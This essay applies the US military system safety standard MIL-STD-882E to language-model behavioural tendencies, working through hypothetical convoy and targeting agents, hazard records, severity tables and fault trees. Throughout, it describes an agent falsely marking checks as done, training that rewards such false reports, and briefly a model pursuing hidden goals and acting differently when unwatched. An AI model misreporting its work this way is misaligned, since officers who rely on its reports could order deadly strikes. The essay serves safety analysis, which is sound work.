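# Applying the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, to the behavioral tendencies of language models

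## The military safety standard and the behavior of language models

MIL-STD-882, first published in 1969, is the US military's standard method for system safety, the engineering discipline of finding ways a system could accidentally kill, injure or do damage, and removing them or making them less likely. It gives engineers a shared vocabulary for dangers and separate scales for how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. It also requires an official with the right authority to accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

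MIL-STD-882 is an awkward fit for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and, increasingly, to operate other software. Some of the harm they could do would come from faulty code, as with older software, but much of it would come from how a model tends to behave. For example, a model might report a check it never made or go along with a commander's mistaken guess. These tendencies come from training and are not located in any single part of the model. The US military already uses several commercial models on a large scale, so it matters in practice whether a safety engineer can still record such tendencies as hazards and rate them.

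### Origins and current edition

The first edition of MIL-STD-882, published in July 1969, made a system safety program mandatory for everything the Pentagon bought. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) traces the later editions. Severity ratings came before probability ratings, which 882A (1977) introduced along with the idea that someone must formally accept a risk. 882B (1984) first covered software in detail, and 882C (1993) folded the separate software tasks into the general hazard analysis. In 2000, during a drive to make military standards less prescriptive, 882D kept the goals but dropped the descriptions of the tasks for meeting them.

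Government and industry both wanted the tasks back, and 882E, the edition now in force, restored them. Its base text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is dated 11 May 2012. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds amendments called Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the main purpose of Change 1 was to address harm to civilians, by defining it and by adding its mitigation to the requirements that a program may have to meet. Change 1 also reworded one general section to make it contractually binding. None of the amendments that Hales lists changes the rating tables.

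Nothing newer has replaced 882E. Its successor, 882F, was still only planned when DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported on the revision in *MIL-STD-882E*, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety publication that May. On its web page about system safety engineering, the Department of Defense calls it imperative to develop the field further to deal with autonomous systems, AI features and the growing complexity of software.

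### Hazard, mishap and risk

MIL-STD-882 defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, loss of property or environmental damage. A hazard is "a real or potential condition that could lead to" such an event. A causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Risk combines the severity of the mishap and the probability that it will occur.

In a hypothetical example, a brigade command post uses a language-model agent to help plan supply convoys. For each route, the agent is supposed to look up each bridge's load limit in a database and tell the staff whether the trucks can cross. One day it skips the lookup and reports that the trucks can cross every bridge. The staff approve the route, a bridge collapses under a loaded truck, and the driver dies. The collapse and the death are the mishap. The hazard is the condition that made the mishap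 possible, which is a convoy plan with an unchecked bridge that everyone believes the agent has checked. The agent's tendency to report checks it never made is a causal factor or, on a broader reading of "condition", a hazard in itself.

Probability here means the probability of the mishap, and the false report is only one step toward it. Most bridges would hold anyway, and an engineer officer might catch the error, so an agent could make false reports quite often while bridges collapsed very rarely.

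The standard divides the work into eight elements. A program usually follows them in order but may have to repeat some.

1. **Document the approach.** The program manager, who is the government official in charge, and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, and set up a tracking system that records every hazard from discovery to closure.
2. **Identify hazards.** Analysts search the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people), the intended use and the operating environment.
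3. **Assess risk.** They give each hazard a severity category and a probability level, based on the mishap it could lead to.
4. **Identify mitigation measures.** They list ways to remove the hazard or shrink its risk, with design changes ahead of warnings and training, and estimate what each would achieve.
5. **Reduce risk.** The program chooses among those measures, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and puts them in place.
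6. **Verify the reduction.** Engineers confirm by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that each measure is there and that it works.
7. **Accept the risk.** An official with the authority to do so accepts what remains before anyone or anything faces the hazard.
8. **Manage risk over the life cycle.** After the system enters service, the program office watches for accidents, new uses and changes to hardware or software, and revises the assessment when they call for it.

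### The three rating tables

Severity depends on the worst harm to people, environmental damage or financial loss that the mishap could cause. Meeting any one of the criteria in a category's row is enough to put a mishap in that category.

| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
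| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The probability table describes each level in words, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet or inventory. A program may attach numbers to these descriptions.

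| Probability level | One item, over its life | Fleet or inventory |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | Will happen several times |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible |
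| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

The meaning of "the life of an item" is much less clear for a language model than for a truck, because thousands of people query the model at once and its supplier may replace it within months.

A severity category and a probability level together form a risk assessment code. For instance, a death likely to happen at some point in an item's life gets the code 1C. The risk matrix maps each code to one of four risk levels.

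| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 Catastrophic** | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| **2 Critical** | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **3 Marginal** | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **4 Negligible** | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

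A Catastrophic, Critical or Marginal mishap rates at least Medium, however improbable it is, unless the program eliminates the hazard. Only Negligible mishaps can rate Low. The Department of Defense reserves Level F, the level for eliminated hazards, for those that are no longer present, and a program cannot reach it through doctrine, training or warnings. In the invented command post, an order to double-check the agent's reports might make a collapse less likely, but it would not eliminate the hazard.

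Within the Catastrophic row, the risk level depends on probability. The same bridge collapse is a High risk at Occasional, Serious at Remote and Medium at Improbable. So once an analyst accepts that a model's error could kill someone, the argument is nearly all about likelihood, the rating for which software offers the least evidence. The standard says that past data cannot supply the probability that a software function will fail, so it adds a separate rating for software in general, based on severity and on how much control the software has.

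### When the standard binds a supplier

A military contractor has to follow MIL-STD-882E only when its contract requires it. If the contract names the standard but no specific tasks, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory. Section 3 contains the definitions, and Section 4 contains the eight elements, the rating tables and the rules for software. Each task restored in 2012, such as a subsystem hazard analysis or a safety assessment report, is mandatory only if the contract names it.

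The government's own programs have had a broader duty to apply the standard. According to *MIL-STD-882E* (Walker, 2012), a 2004 policy memorandum required the previous edition in all developmental and sustaining engineering, and the Pentagon's main acquisition instruction adopted the requirement in 2008. A program manager could therefore be required to apply the standard when a supplier was not, because the supplier's contract did not mention it.

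If a contract invokes the standard, a commercial chat model is not exempt, because the standard's definition of software expressly includes off-the-shelf products. But the standard applies to a *system*, which it defines as the hardware, software, people, data and services that perform a designated function in a stated environment. A general chat service has no designated function. The same model may rewrite a memo and then summarize a maintenance manual, so an analyst who has to identify hazards from "the intended use" has little information to work from. The analysis becomes workable when someone builds the model into a tool with a specific function, such as the hypothetical convoy planner.

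The US military now uses models in both ways. Its general portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The Pentagon presented its version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

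Commercial models also run on classified networks, closer to operations. Until 2026, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models in the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from Palantir. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers after a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official told reporters that users liked the newer ChatGPT models better and found Grok faster. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, lists seven priority projects from a January 2026 memorandum by the Secretary of War. One of them, which is similar to the invented command post, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support.

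These models go through official checks, but mostly for security. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) notes that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its approval. All three models on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, a rating of whether a computing environment may hold sensitive unclassified data. Because the rating covers data security, a model could meet it in full and still report a bridge inspection that never happened.

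The pace of deployment is another difficulty. The same January memorandum calls for the newest models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release. According to Courtney, authorizing software on the services' networks usually takes three to six months or longer. The memorandum also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models whose behavior does not fully match what their users want. If a hazard analysis took half a year, the military would already have replaced the model it described, perhaps several times.

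Outsiders can't be sure whether the contracts with the AI companies call for MIL-STD-882E. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages on the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, but many of the documents are heavily redacted.

One legible clause shows that a contract can at least address a model's behavior. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon used the clause to request a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Whether the clause took effect is disputed. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation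 within hours. Either way, someone in the Pentagon tried to buy a behavioral tendency by writing it into a contract, and a clause limiting false reports could take the same form.

### Dispositions, capabilities and bugs

A refusal rate describes a disposition, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, whereas a capability is what the model is able to do. A model is often able to fulfill a request that it declines, which is why a customer might want to negotiate how often it declines.

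The hypothetical convoy agent shows how much capability and disposition can differ. It may be fully able to query the database of load limits and read the answer correctly, yet skip the query in one case out of fifty and write that it made it. A capability test would miss this, since a handful of successful queries is enough to show the ability. To find the disposition, testers have to run a propensity test, in which they give the agent many ordinary planning jobs where it is free to skip the query and count how often it does.

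The agent's tendency also differs from an ordinary software bug, where code does something its programmers didn't intend. An engineer can usually reproduce a bug, trace it to particular lines, correct them and rerun the test. The convoy agent may have no such lines to correct. The program that runs the model works exactly as written. It multiplies an input by billions of stored numbers, the model's parameters, and picks each next word at random from the resulting probabilities. The tendency to claim a check the agent didn't make lies somewhere in those numbers taken together, and because of the random choice, the same request may produce a real lookup one time and a false report the next. The usual remedy is more training, which can shift other tendencies as well.

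Training produces dispositions in roughly two stages. Developers first adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can imitate many kinds of writers, both careful and careless. Developers then have the model attempt tasks, and human raters or automatic graders score the attempts based only on what they can observe. Developers adjust the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

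Some invented numbers show where that leads. Suppose that, early in training, the convoy agent does one of three things equally often:

- It runs the lookup and reports the result. The grader always marks this correct, for a score of 1.
- It skips the lookup and admits it. The grader marks the job incomplete, for a score of 0.
- It skips the lookup and reports that the bridges are fine. The grader cannot see whether a lookup took place and only compares the answer with the truth. If 19 bridges in 20 are in fact fine, this earns 0.95 on average.

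The average score is 0.65. A common form of training strengthens or weakens each behavior according to how far its score is above or below the average. The honest lookup gets +0.35, the false report +0.30 and the honest admission −0.65. So although nobody programmed or wanted the false report, training strengthens it almost as much as the real lookup, and drives out the honest admission, which is the only harmless alternative to doing the check. If training went on long enough, the real lookup should win because it scores 0.05 higher than the false report. But if a penalty for slow answers lowered the lookup's score by more than 0.05, the false report would win instead.

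Safety engineers have dealt before with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, most visibly in self-driving cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares two standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 attributes hazards to malfunctioning behavior, which implies that a vehicle that carries out its design perfectly will be safe. ISO 21448 also covers harm from functions that work as designed but are inadequate, either because the specification is incomplete or because the technology is limited. The paper describes a driving system that its makers programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The software did what its designers intended, but the company had to recall it as a safety defect.

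Koopman and Widen wrote about vehicles, and a language model's false report fits neither standard neatly. The report departs from what the designers intended, as a malfunction does, but no component has failed and no defect in the code explains it. A technical limit doesn't explain it either, because the agent could have run the lookup. An analyst using MIL-STD-882E doesn't have to resolve this, because the standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, whether or not anything has malfunctioned. A disposition can be such a condition. The definition doesn't specify how narrowly to describe the hazard, however. "The model is sometimes dishonest" and "the agent reports a bridge check that it did not run" would both qualify, but only the second is specific enough for an engineer to rate.

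## Describing a behavioral tendency as a hazard and rating its severity

Where a disposition is written in a hazard record determines whether anyone can rate its severity and what would count as fixing it. The differences between placements are easier to see in a case with more at stake than a convoy.

Suppose the invented command post runs a second language-model agent for targeting. It merges reports from drones, ground sensors and patrols into a picture of where enemy units are. When it finds a likely target, it drafts a nomination for an officer to approve or reject. The nomination is a short form giving the location, the evidence and a proposed weapon. The agent can also redirect a surveillance drone for a closer look.

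Before a nomination goes to the officer, the agent should query the no-strike list, which names places such as hospitals that forces may not attack, and get a picture of the location taken within the last 30 minutes. It should mark the nomination as verified only after doing both. Like the convoy agent, though, it sometimes marks a check as done without running it, mostly when the drone is far away and a new picture would take 15 minutes.

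### Hazard, cause or source of a dangerous state

The shortest entry puts the tendency itself in the hazard field: "The agent marks checks as done when it has not run them." The standard's broad definition of a hazard allows this, and an advantage is that the record would stay open for as long as the model kept the tendency.

A behavioral tendency that isn't tied to a specific function could lead to almost any mishap, so its severity is hard to rate. The analyst would have to either assume the worst, which would make nearly every tendency of every model Catastrophic, or pick a category arbitrarily.

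The entry also understates the value of a good repair. Suppose engineers no longer let the model set the "verified" mark and have ordinary software set it only when the logs show both a query and a fresh picture. The agent may be as prone to false claims as before, but it can no longer put a false mark in front of the officer. If the hazard is defined as the disposition, the program can lower the probability but can never close the record.

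Alternatively, the analyst could list the disposition as a causal factor, alongside sensor errors and mistyped coordinates, under a hazard that any targeting system would already have, such as "a weapon is aimed at an unconfirmed location". A tendency could qualify even if it arguably isn't a mechanism in the way that a stuck valve is. The standard uses the term "mechanism" loosely, and its task on hazard tracking gives software as an example of a causal factor.

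The practical problem is that several steps separate the cause from the hazard. After the false mark is made and before the weapon is aimed, an officer reads the form, believes it and approves it. If the record omits those steps, nobody reading it has a reason to ask why the officer believed the mark. The tracking system must contain hazards, mishaps, risk ratings, mitigation measures, status, verification and acceptances, but it must include causal factors only if the contract names a task that requires them. Without such a task, a disposition entered only as a cause might never appear in the official record.

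The remaining option is to record as the hazard the state that the disposition puts the system in, here "a nomination wrongly marked as verified is before the officer." The standard's guidance favors this. In its advisory appendix on software, the Department of Defense asks analysts to closely examine software that moves the system into "a state that could lead directly to a mishap". The standard's task on functional hazard analysis treats the consequences of a functional failure as hazards, and calls for both the next effect and the final outcome. A false mark is a failure of the verification function, even though no part has broken.

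Describing the state has other benefits:

- Engineers can observe it, by comparing the marks with the logs. They don't need a theory of why the model did it.
- It collects all the causes in one place. A database outage that returns a blank, which other software then reads as "no conflict", produces the same false mark as the disposition does.
- It belongs to a particular function, so it leads to a particular mishap with a severity.

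The main drawback is that one disposition is scattered over many records. If the supplier's next release made false marks twice as common, the program would have to find every hazard the change affects. So it seems best to put the state in the hazard field and the disposition in the causal factor field, always in the same words so that a search will find it.

The FAA (2000), which regulates US civil aviation, defines a "contributory hazard" as an unsafe act or condition that contributes to an accident, which can include initiating events. Under that definition, the false mark would itself be a hazard. MIL-STD-882E instead separates hazards from causal factors, which is more useful here because it requires the analyst to write down what the disposition does to the system.

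### The record for the targeting agent

With the fields from the hazard-tracking task, the main part of the invented record looks like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Targeting agent, brigade command post |
| Applicability | One release of the model, with its current instructions and tools |
| System mode | Live operations, with an officer approving each nomination |
| Causal factor | The agent marks a check as done when it has not run it, more often when the check would be slow |
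| Hazard | A nomination wrongly marked as verified is before the officer |
| Effects | The officer treats the location as confirmed and does not order another look |
| Mishap | A strike kills friendly soldiers or civilians |
| Severity | 1 Catastrophic |
| Initial risk assessment code | 1, with the probability letter still to come |

The hazard is a wrongly *marked* nomination, even if the target is correct. The enemy will often be at the location on the form, so a unit could go through months of false marks without a mishap and conclude that the agent was reliable.

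The causal factor contains no word like "lies" or "deceives". The agent may have skipped the check because the shortcut scored well in training, or because it lost track of which steps it had finished. The record is valid either way, but the reason will matter to whoever tries to fix the behavior.

The wording "before the officer" identifies the point where the false mark becomes dangerous. The officer does not necessarily remove that danger. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for the US Navy, cites research in which people rated advice from machines below advice from humans, whatever its quality, but followed it more often. For Kroll and Berzins, the presence of a human matters less than whether that person can notice a problem and respond to it. The false mark takes away the officer's main reason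 to look again, since an officer who saw "not verified" would probably send the drone.

The hazard-tracking task calls for an applicability field that identifies the specific software release to which a hazard applies. When the supplier replaces the model, the new release could have the tendency more strongly, less strongly or not at all, so the record needs review before it is used for that release.

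### The same tendency in a supply tool

The same model, with the same disposition, could also run a hypothetical tool that orders spare parts for the camp's kitchen and laundry machines. The agent should compare each part number with the machine's manual before marking the order as checked, but sometimes it skips the comparison and marks the order anyway. The hazard is now an order wrongly marked as checked. The worst mishap might be a burned-out washing machine worth $20,000, which is Negligible if nobody could get hurt.

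If both mishaps were rated Occasional, the targeting record would get the code 1C, a High risk, and the laundry record would get 4C, a Low risk. The model is the same in both systems and might skip checks equally often. The ratings differ only because a skipped check has more severe consequences in the targeting system.

If the brigade later let the supply tool order brake parts for trucks, the severity would rise to Catastrophic even though the model hadn't changed. A supplier therefore can't deliver a model with a severity rating attached. At best, the supplier can report how often the model skips a check under certain conditions, and the program that builds the tool has to work out the severity.

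Severity can also vary within one agent. The targeting agent should check for other aircraft along the route before it redirects the drone. If it falsely marks that check as done and the drone hits a power line and falls in an empty field, the category depends largely on the drone's price. The mishap is Marginal if the drone is worth $500,000 and Critical if it is worth $2 million. If the drone could hit a helicopter with a crew on board, the mishap is Catastrophic.

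Some costly errors aren't mishaps under the standard. If the supply tool ordered 500 washing-machine belts that the camp didn't need, the money would be gone but nothing would be damaged or lost. The standard's definition of monetary loss covers repair, replacement, cleanup, injury, liabilities and fines that result from a mishap, so it wouldn't include the money spent on the belts.

"Use" has to include everything the agent can access, not only its assigned task. If the laundry agent could also send messages on the brigade's network or run commands on its computers, the worst case would no longer be limited to a washing machine, and a rating based on the intended use alone would be too low. For a disposition such as working around restrictions, access may matter more to severity than the assigned task does.

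### One death, a war and a bad judgment

The Catastrophic category starts at a single death and has no upper limit. If a false mark led the brigade to shell another country's border post, it could start a war. This is plausible, since researchers have seen language models escalate conflicts in simulated war games. The mishap would still get a severity rating of 1, the same as a strike that killed one soldier.

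This can give perverse results when the worse event is also the less likely one. The standard generally treats Improbable as less than one in a million. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over some period of use the chance of a strike that kills one person by mistake is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a strike that starts a war with 100,000 deaths is 1 in 2 million. With the standard's example numbers, the single death is Remote (code 1D) and its risk is Serious, while the war is Improbable (code 1E) and its risk is only Medium. Yet the expected number of deaths from the war is 0.05, which is 5,000 times the 0.00001 expected from the strike that kills one person.

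Other fields of risk analysis distinguish between individual and societal risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk and who made this distinction. In current usage, individual risk is the yearly probability that a single person dies, and societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many. MIL-STD-882E's severity table has no counterpart to societal risk.

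A program could add one. The standard permits tailored tables if they derive from the originals and the relevant military department formally approves them. Splitting Catastrophic into several bands by number of deaths would probably qualify, but the program would also have to decide how the new bands map to risk levels. Tailoring is an established practice. *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) was the second version of a document that the Space and Missile Systems Center first issued in 2012. The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has also been working on risk assessment for AI, which *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presented as one of the command's safety initiatives.

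The severity scale also leaves out harm that is not physical or financial, which is a large omission when the system being rated mainly produces judgments. If the targeting agent falsely marks a report of an enemy retreat as verified, and the commander calls off an attack that would have succeeded, this is not a mishap unless someone is hurt or something is damaged. Nor does the scale count a diplomatic quarrel, or a staff's gradual loss of trust in its own intelligence.

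Koopman and Widen found a similar gap with self-driving taxis. San Francisco's fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work. No one definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, but they delayed and distracted responders. Koopman and Widen propose widening "loss" to include negative effects on society, and defining risk by how important the consequences are to the people affected, including the importance of a pattern of losses. Under that definition, a program could have to rate fifty false marks together, even if each did no damage.

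*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal that would at least require the Pentagon to collect such cases. Reportable incidents would include an AI system operating outside approved guardrails, performing materially worse, causing unintended harm, or foreseeably being able to cause it. A false mark would probably be reportable once someone found it. But a program that rated incidents using only the standard's severity table would still have no category for one without physical harm or loss.

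### Whose intention makes a death unintentional

The definition of a mishap includes the word "unintentional" but doesn't specify whose intention counts. That question doesn't arise when a tire bursts, but it does when an officer orders a strike that is meant to kill.

In the invented case, the officer meant to kill an artillery crew but killed farmers, so the deaths were unintentional in the ordinary sense. The definition of a hazard is slightly harder to apply, because it refers to an "unplanned event" and the strike was planned. A strict reader might add that the standard expressly counts environmental damage from planned events as a mishap but has no such provision for deaths. Still, it seems better to treat the strike as unplanned, because the officer planned a strike on a verified artillery position and no such strike took place.

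The standard is harder to apply if the model has aims of its own. So far, nothing in the example requires the agent to have any. But suppose training had left it with something like a goal, perhaps to get as many nominations approved as possible, and it marked checks as done because officers approve verified nominations. Or suppose, far worse, that it was pursuing the strike itself. If a model's goal counted as an intention, the deaths it aimed at would no longer be unintentional, so the standard would not cover them and the most dangerous behavior would go unrated.

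The standard's definitions are a good reason to ignore the model's goal. They tie a system's function to "specified results", and people are the ones who specify them. If a death was not among those results, it was unintentional, regardless of what happened inside the component that caused it. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 is more explicit because it defines a malfunction relative to the design intent. Koopman and Widen add a similar note to their definition of loss, saying that the allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred.

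Entering the disposition as a causal factor ensures that somebody rates the harm, and it doesn't stop the security office from working on the same problem. A reasonable objection is that a model that really pursued a goal is perhaps a matter for security officers, like a spy or saboteur, just as the army treats a soldier's deliberate killing of a comrade as a murder rather than a mishap. The defenses do differ, because a model with a goal might wait until no one is looking, unlike a worn-out part. But security officers mostly look for an outside attacker, and in this case there would be none.

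### What Change 1 did about civilian harm

A commander may approve a strike knowing that it will probably kill civilians nearby, even though killing them is not its purpose. Those deaths are hard to call unintentional, so they seem to fall outside the standard under the 2012 text. The 2023 amendments in Change 1 cover them in part.

Hales quotes the new wording, which appears in three places. The foreword now lists "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the Pentagon's commitments, beside protecting personnel from accidental death. A new definition of civilian harm, which does not use the word "unintentional", covers civilian deaths and injuries, and damage to civilian objects that are not military objectives, as a result of military operations during hostilities. Requirements on civilian harm are also now among the examples of requirements that a program has to identify where they apply,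 write into the system's specifications, and pass down to subcontractors and suppliers.

Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, so civilian harm as such is not a new kind of mishap, and an analyst does not have to give it a severity category or a probability level. The accidental death of a civilian was already Catastrophic before 2023, because the severity table applies regardless of who died.

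The change grew out of the Pentagon's action plan on civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to make a munition safe, abort it after launch or adjust the size of its explosion. A model that drafts nominations is very different from this hardware, but *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) includes AI tools for targeting and the management of no-strike lists among the areas where engineering can help protect civilians.

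A requirement may suit a disposition better than a rating does. The invented program could require that no nomination reach the officer unless a log shows a query of the no-strike list for that exact location. Engineers could test this requirement directly, and the program could pass it down to the model's supplier. It would apply even if no one could estimate how often false marks kill people.

The coverage gets weaker as the harm becomes less direct. If a strike destroyed a pumping station, the damage to the station would be civilian harm. The effects on a town left without clean water would fall under a second sentence of the definition, which covers essential services and the systems that civilian life depends on. The military considers these effects only "to the extent practicable". The Pentagon's general policy on civilian harm, issued in December 2023, has nearly the same definition,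 but as DeLuca and Vega quote it, it omits the reference to hostilities and excludes mere inconveniences.

### The objection that this is not safety at all

Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, would object to much of the work on model dispositions before it reached a hazard record. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms from safety engineering and changing their meaning. To an engineer, safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. In AI, they argue, the word has come to refer to alignment (how well a model's goals match what people want) or to limits on what models can do.

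Khlaaf and West have two main complaints about alignment measures. The first is that these measures confuse safety with a system's intent. They assess whether the model has bad goals of its own or whether someone might misuse it, often through hypothetical scenarios, but not what could go wrong while the system is trying to do its specified job. The second is that the measures have no context of use. In aviation, by comparison, regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements, and no test exists for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf and West criticize, for example, claims that a model will not "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe" when nobody has defined or quantified those terms.

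The record for the targeting agent addresses much of this. It describes the context of use, including the officer and the form. Its causal factor is something the agent does, which engineers can confirm from the logs without assuming that the model intends anything. It also supplies a small piece of explicit specification: "Mark a nomination as verified only after a query and a fresh picture." Kroll and Berzins point out that the specification of a machine-learning system is often only implicit in its data, which leaves engineers with nothing explicit to verify the system against.

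Khlaaf and West also allow for this approach. They write that safety includes preventing harm "due to the system intent itself", but also that safety-critical risks arise in an attempt to meet a system's intent, and not from the intent. These statements are consistent if harm can come either from the purpose designers gave the system or from a failed attempt to carry it out. A false mark is clearly the second kind, because it happens while the agent is doing its assigned job. Khlaaf and West also accept that applying systematic safety thinking to tests of AI capabilities can be constructive.

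But several of their points still hold. A hazard record can name a specific context even when its evidence comes from a different one. If the only data on false marks came from a developer's general honesty test, with invented office tasks and no drone, entering that score in a targeting record would be the kind of borrowing they criticize. The program would need tests on something close to the real job.

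The record also doesn't establish how many false marks are too many. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which are bands for how often a safety function may fail when needed. The strictest band allows failure in 0.001 to 0.01 percent of cases, and the loosest in 1 to 10 percent. If the targeting agent skipped one check in fifty, as the convoy agent did, it would fall in the loosest band. Khlaaf and West argue that elected representatives and regulators, not AI companies, should decide what level of risk is tolerable. MIL-STD-882E does give the decision to government officials, but its severity table contains no limit of this kind. A program manager under pressure to field the newest model within 30 days also may not be as independent as Khlaaf and West intend.

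The hardest objection to answer concerns dispositions that nobody has written down. Khlaaf and West argue that training a model for general tasks, when the military needs it for only a few, adds to the ways it can fail. An analyst can write a good record for false marks because they are a familiar problem, and can find other problems by searching for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. But the targeting agent learned from an enormous range of text and tasks unrelated to targeting, and some of its tendencies may appear only in situations that neither the supplier nor the brigade thought to try.

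## Tracing causes with fault trees and with STPA

The record for the targeting agent still lacks a probability letter. To assign one, engineers normally work out which events would have to happen for a strike to kill the wrong people, and how often each happens. Their usual tool is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from a mishap and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an earlier handbook for the nuclear power industry became the leading technical source on the method, and engineers in many other fields adopted it.

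A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not anything has failed. STPA needs no event rates and doesn't produce the probability of a mishap, which a fault tree can do if someone supplies the rates of the small events that lead to it.

### How a fault tree works

The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), guidance for companies that launch and land spacecraft, describes how to build a fault tree. The analyst writes one undesirable event, called the top event, at the top of the page. The analyst then adds the events that could directly cause it below, followed by the causes of each of those, and stops at basic events, which mark the limit of the analysis. In a tree with numbers, the basic events are those with an available rate of occurrence.

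A logic gate connects each event to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur for the event to happen, while an OR gate means that any one is enough. If the causes are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the probability of the event at an AND gate is the product of the causes' probabilities. For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each cause does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if two pumps each fail independently on 1 day in 100, both fail on 1 day in 10,000, and at least one fails on about 1 day in 50.

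With invented numbers, a tree for the targeting agent might look like this:

- Top event: a strike kills friendly soldiers or civilians. This requires all of the following (AND):
  - A nomination wrongly marked as verified reaches the officer. Either of two causes is enough (OR):
    - The agent marks a check as done when it has not run it (rate unknown).
    - A database outage returns a blank, which other software reads as "no conflict" (1 nomination in 10,000).
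  - The officer misses the error and approves the nomination (1 in 100).
  - The strike kills someone it should not (1 in 20).

The last number is fairly low because many unchecked targets will still be correct. Strictly, the officer's number has to be the rate at which officers miss *false* marks, and the 1 in 20 has to apply to the false nominations they approve.

The tree is useful even before anyone calculates probabilities. Analysts look for its minimal cut sets, which *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of basic events that can lead to the top event. This tree has two. The first consists of the agent's false mark, the officer's mistake and a deadly strike, and the second has the outage instead of the false mark. The officer's mistake is in both, so the officer is the only safeguard against either cause.

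For the outage, multiplying 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 gives a probability of 1 in 20 million per nomination. If the brigade sends the officer 50 nominations a day, or 18,250 a year, outages would lead to a fatal strike about once in 1,100 years. An engineer could defend the outage rate using the database's service records, but there are no such records for the agent's false marks.

### Why the false mark has no rate

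Engineers know how often a valve sticks because many similar valves have worn out under recorded stresses. The FAA points out that software does not break or drift out of tolerance, and that comparable operating experience often does not exist. It concludes that a fault tree for software is "not quantitative because of software's non-probabilistic nature." Ordinary code either contains an error or it doesn't, and it normally does the same thing every time it gets the same input.

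That reasoning doesn't quite carry over to a language model. The model picks its words partly at random, so it does have a definite probability of making a false mark in any one exact situation. But that probability changes with the situation, and the mix of situations a brigade faces isn't constant.

Suppose the agent never skips a check when the drone is near and skips 1 in 10 when the drone is far away. If the drone is far away for 20 percent of nominations, the overall rate is 1 in 50. If enemy air defenses then push the drone back so that it is far away for half of nominations, the rate rises to 1 in 20, even though the model hasn't changed. A valve's failure rate also depends on heat and load, but engineers know that those conditions matter and can test across their normal range. The agent's rate might depend on distance, the wording of an order, the length of the conversation or something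 nobody has thought of.

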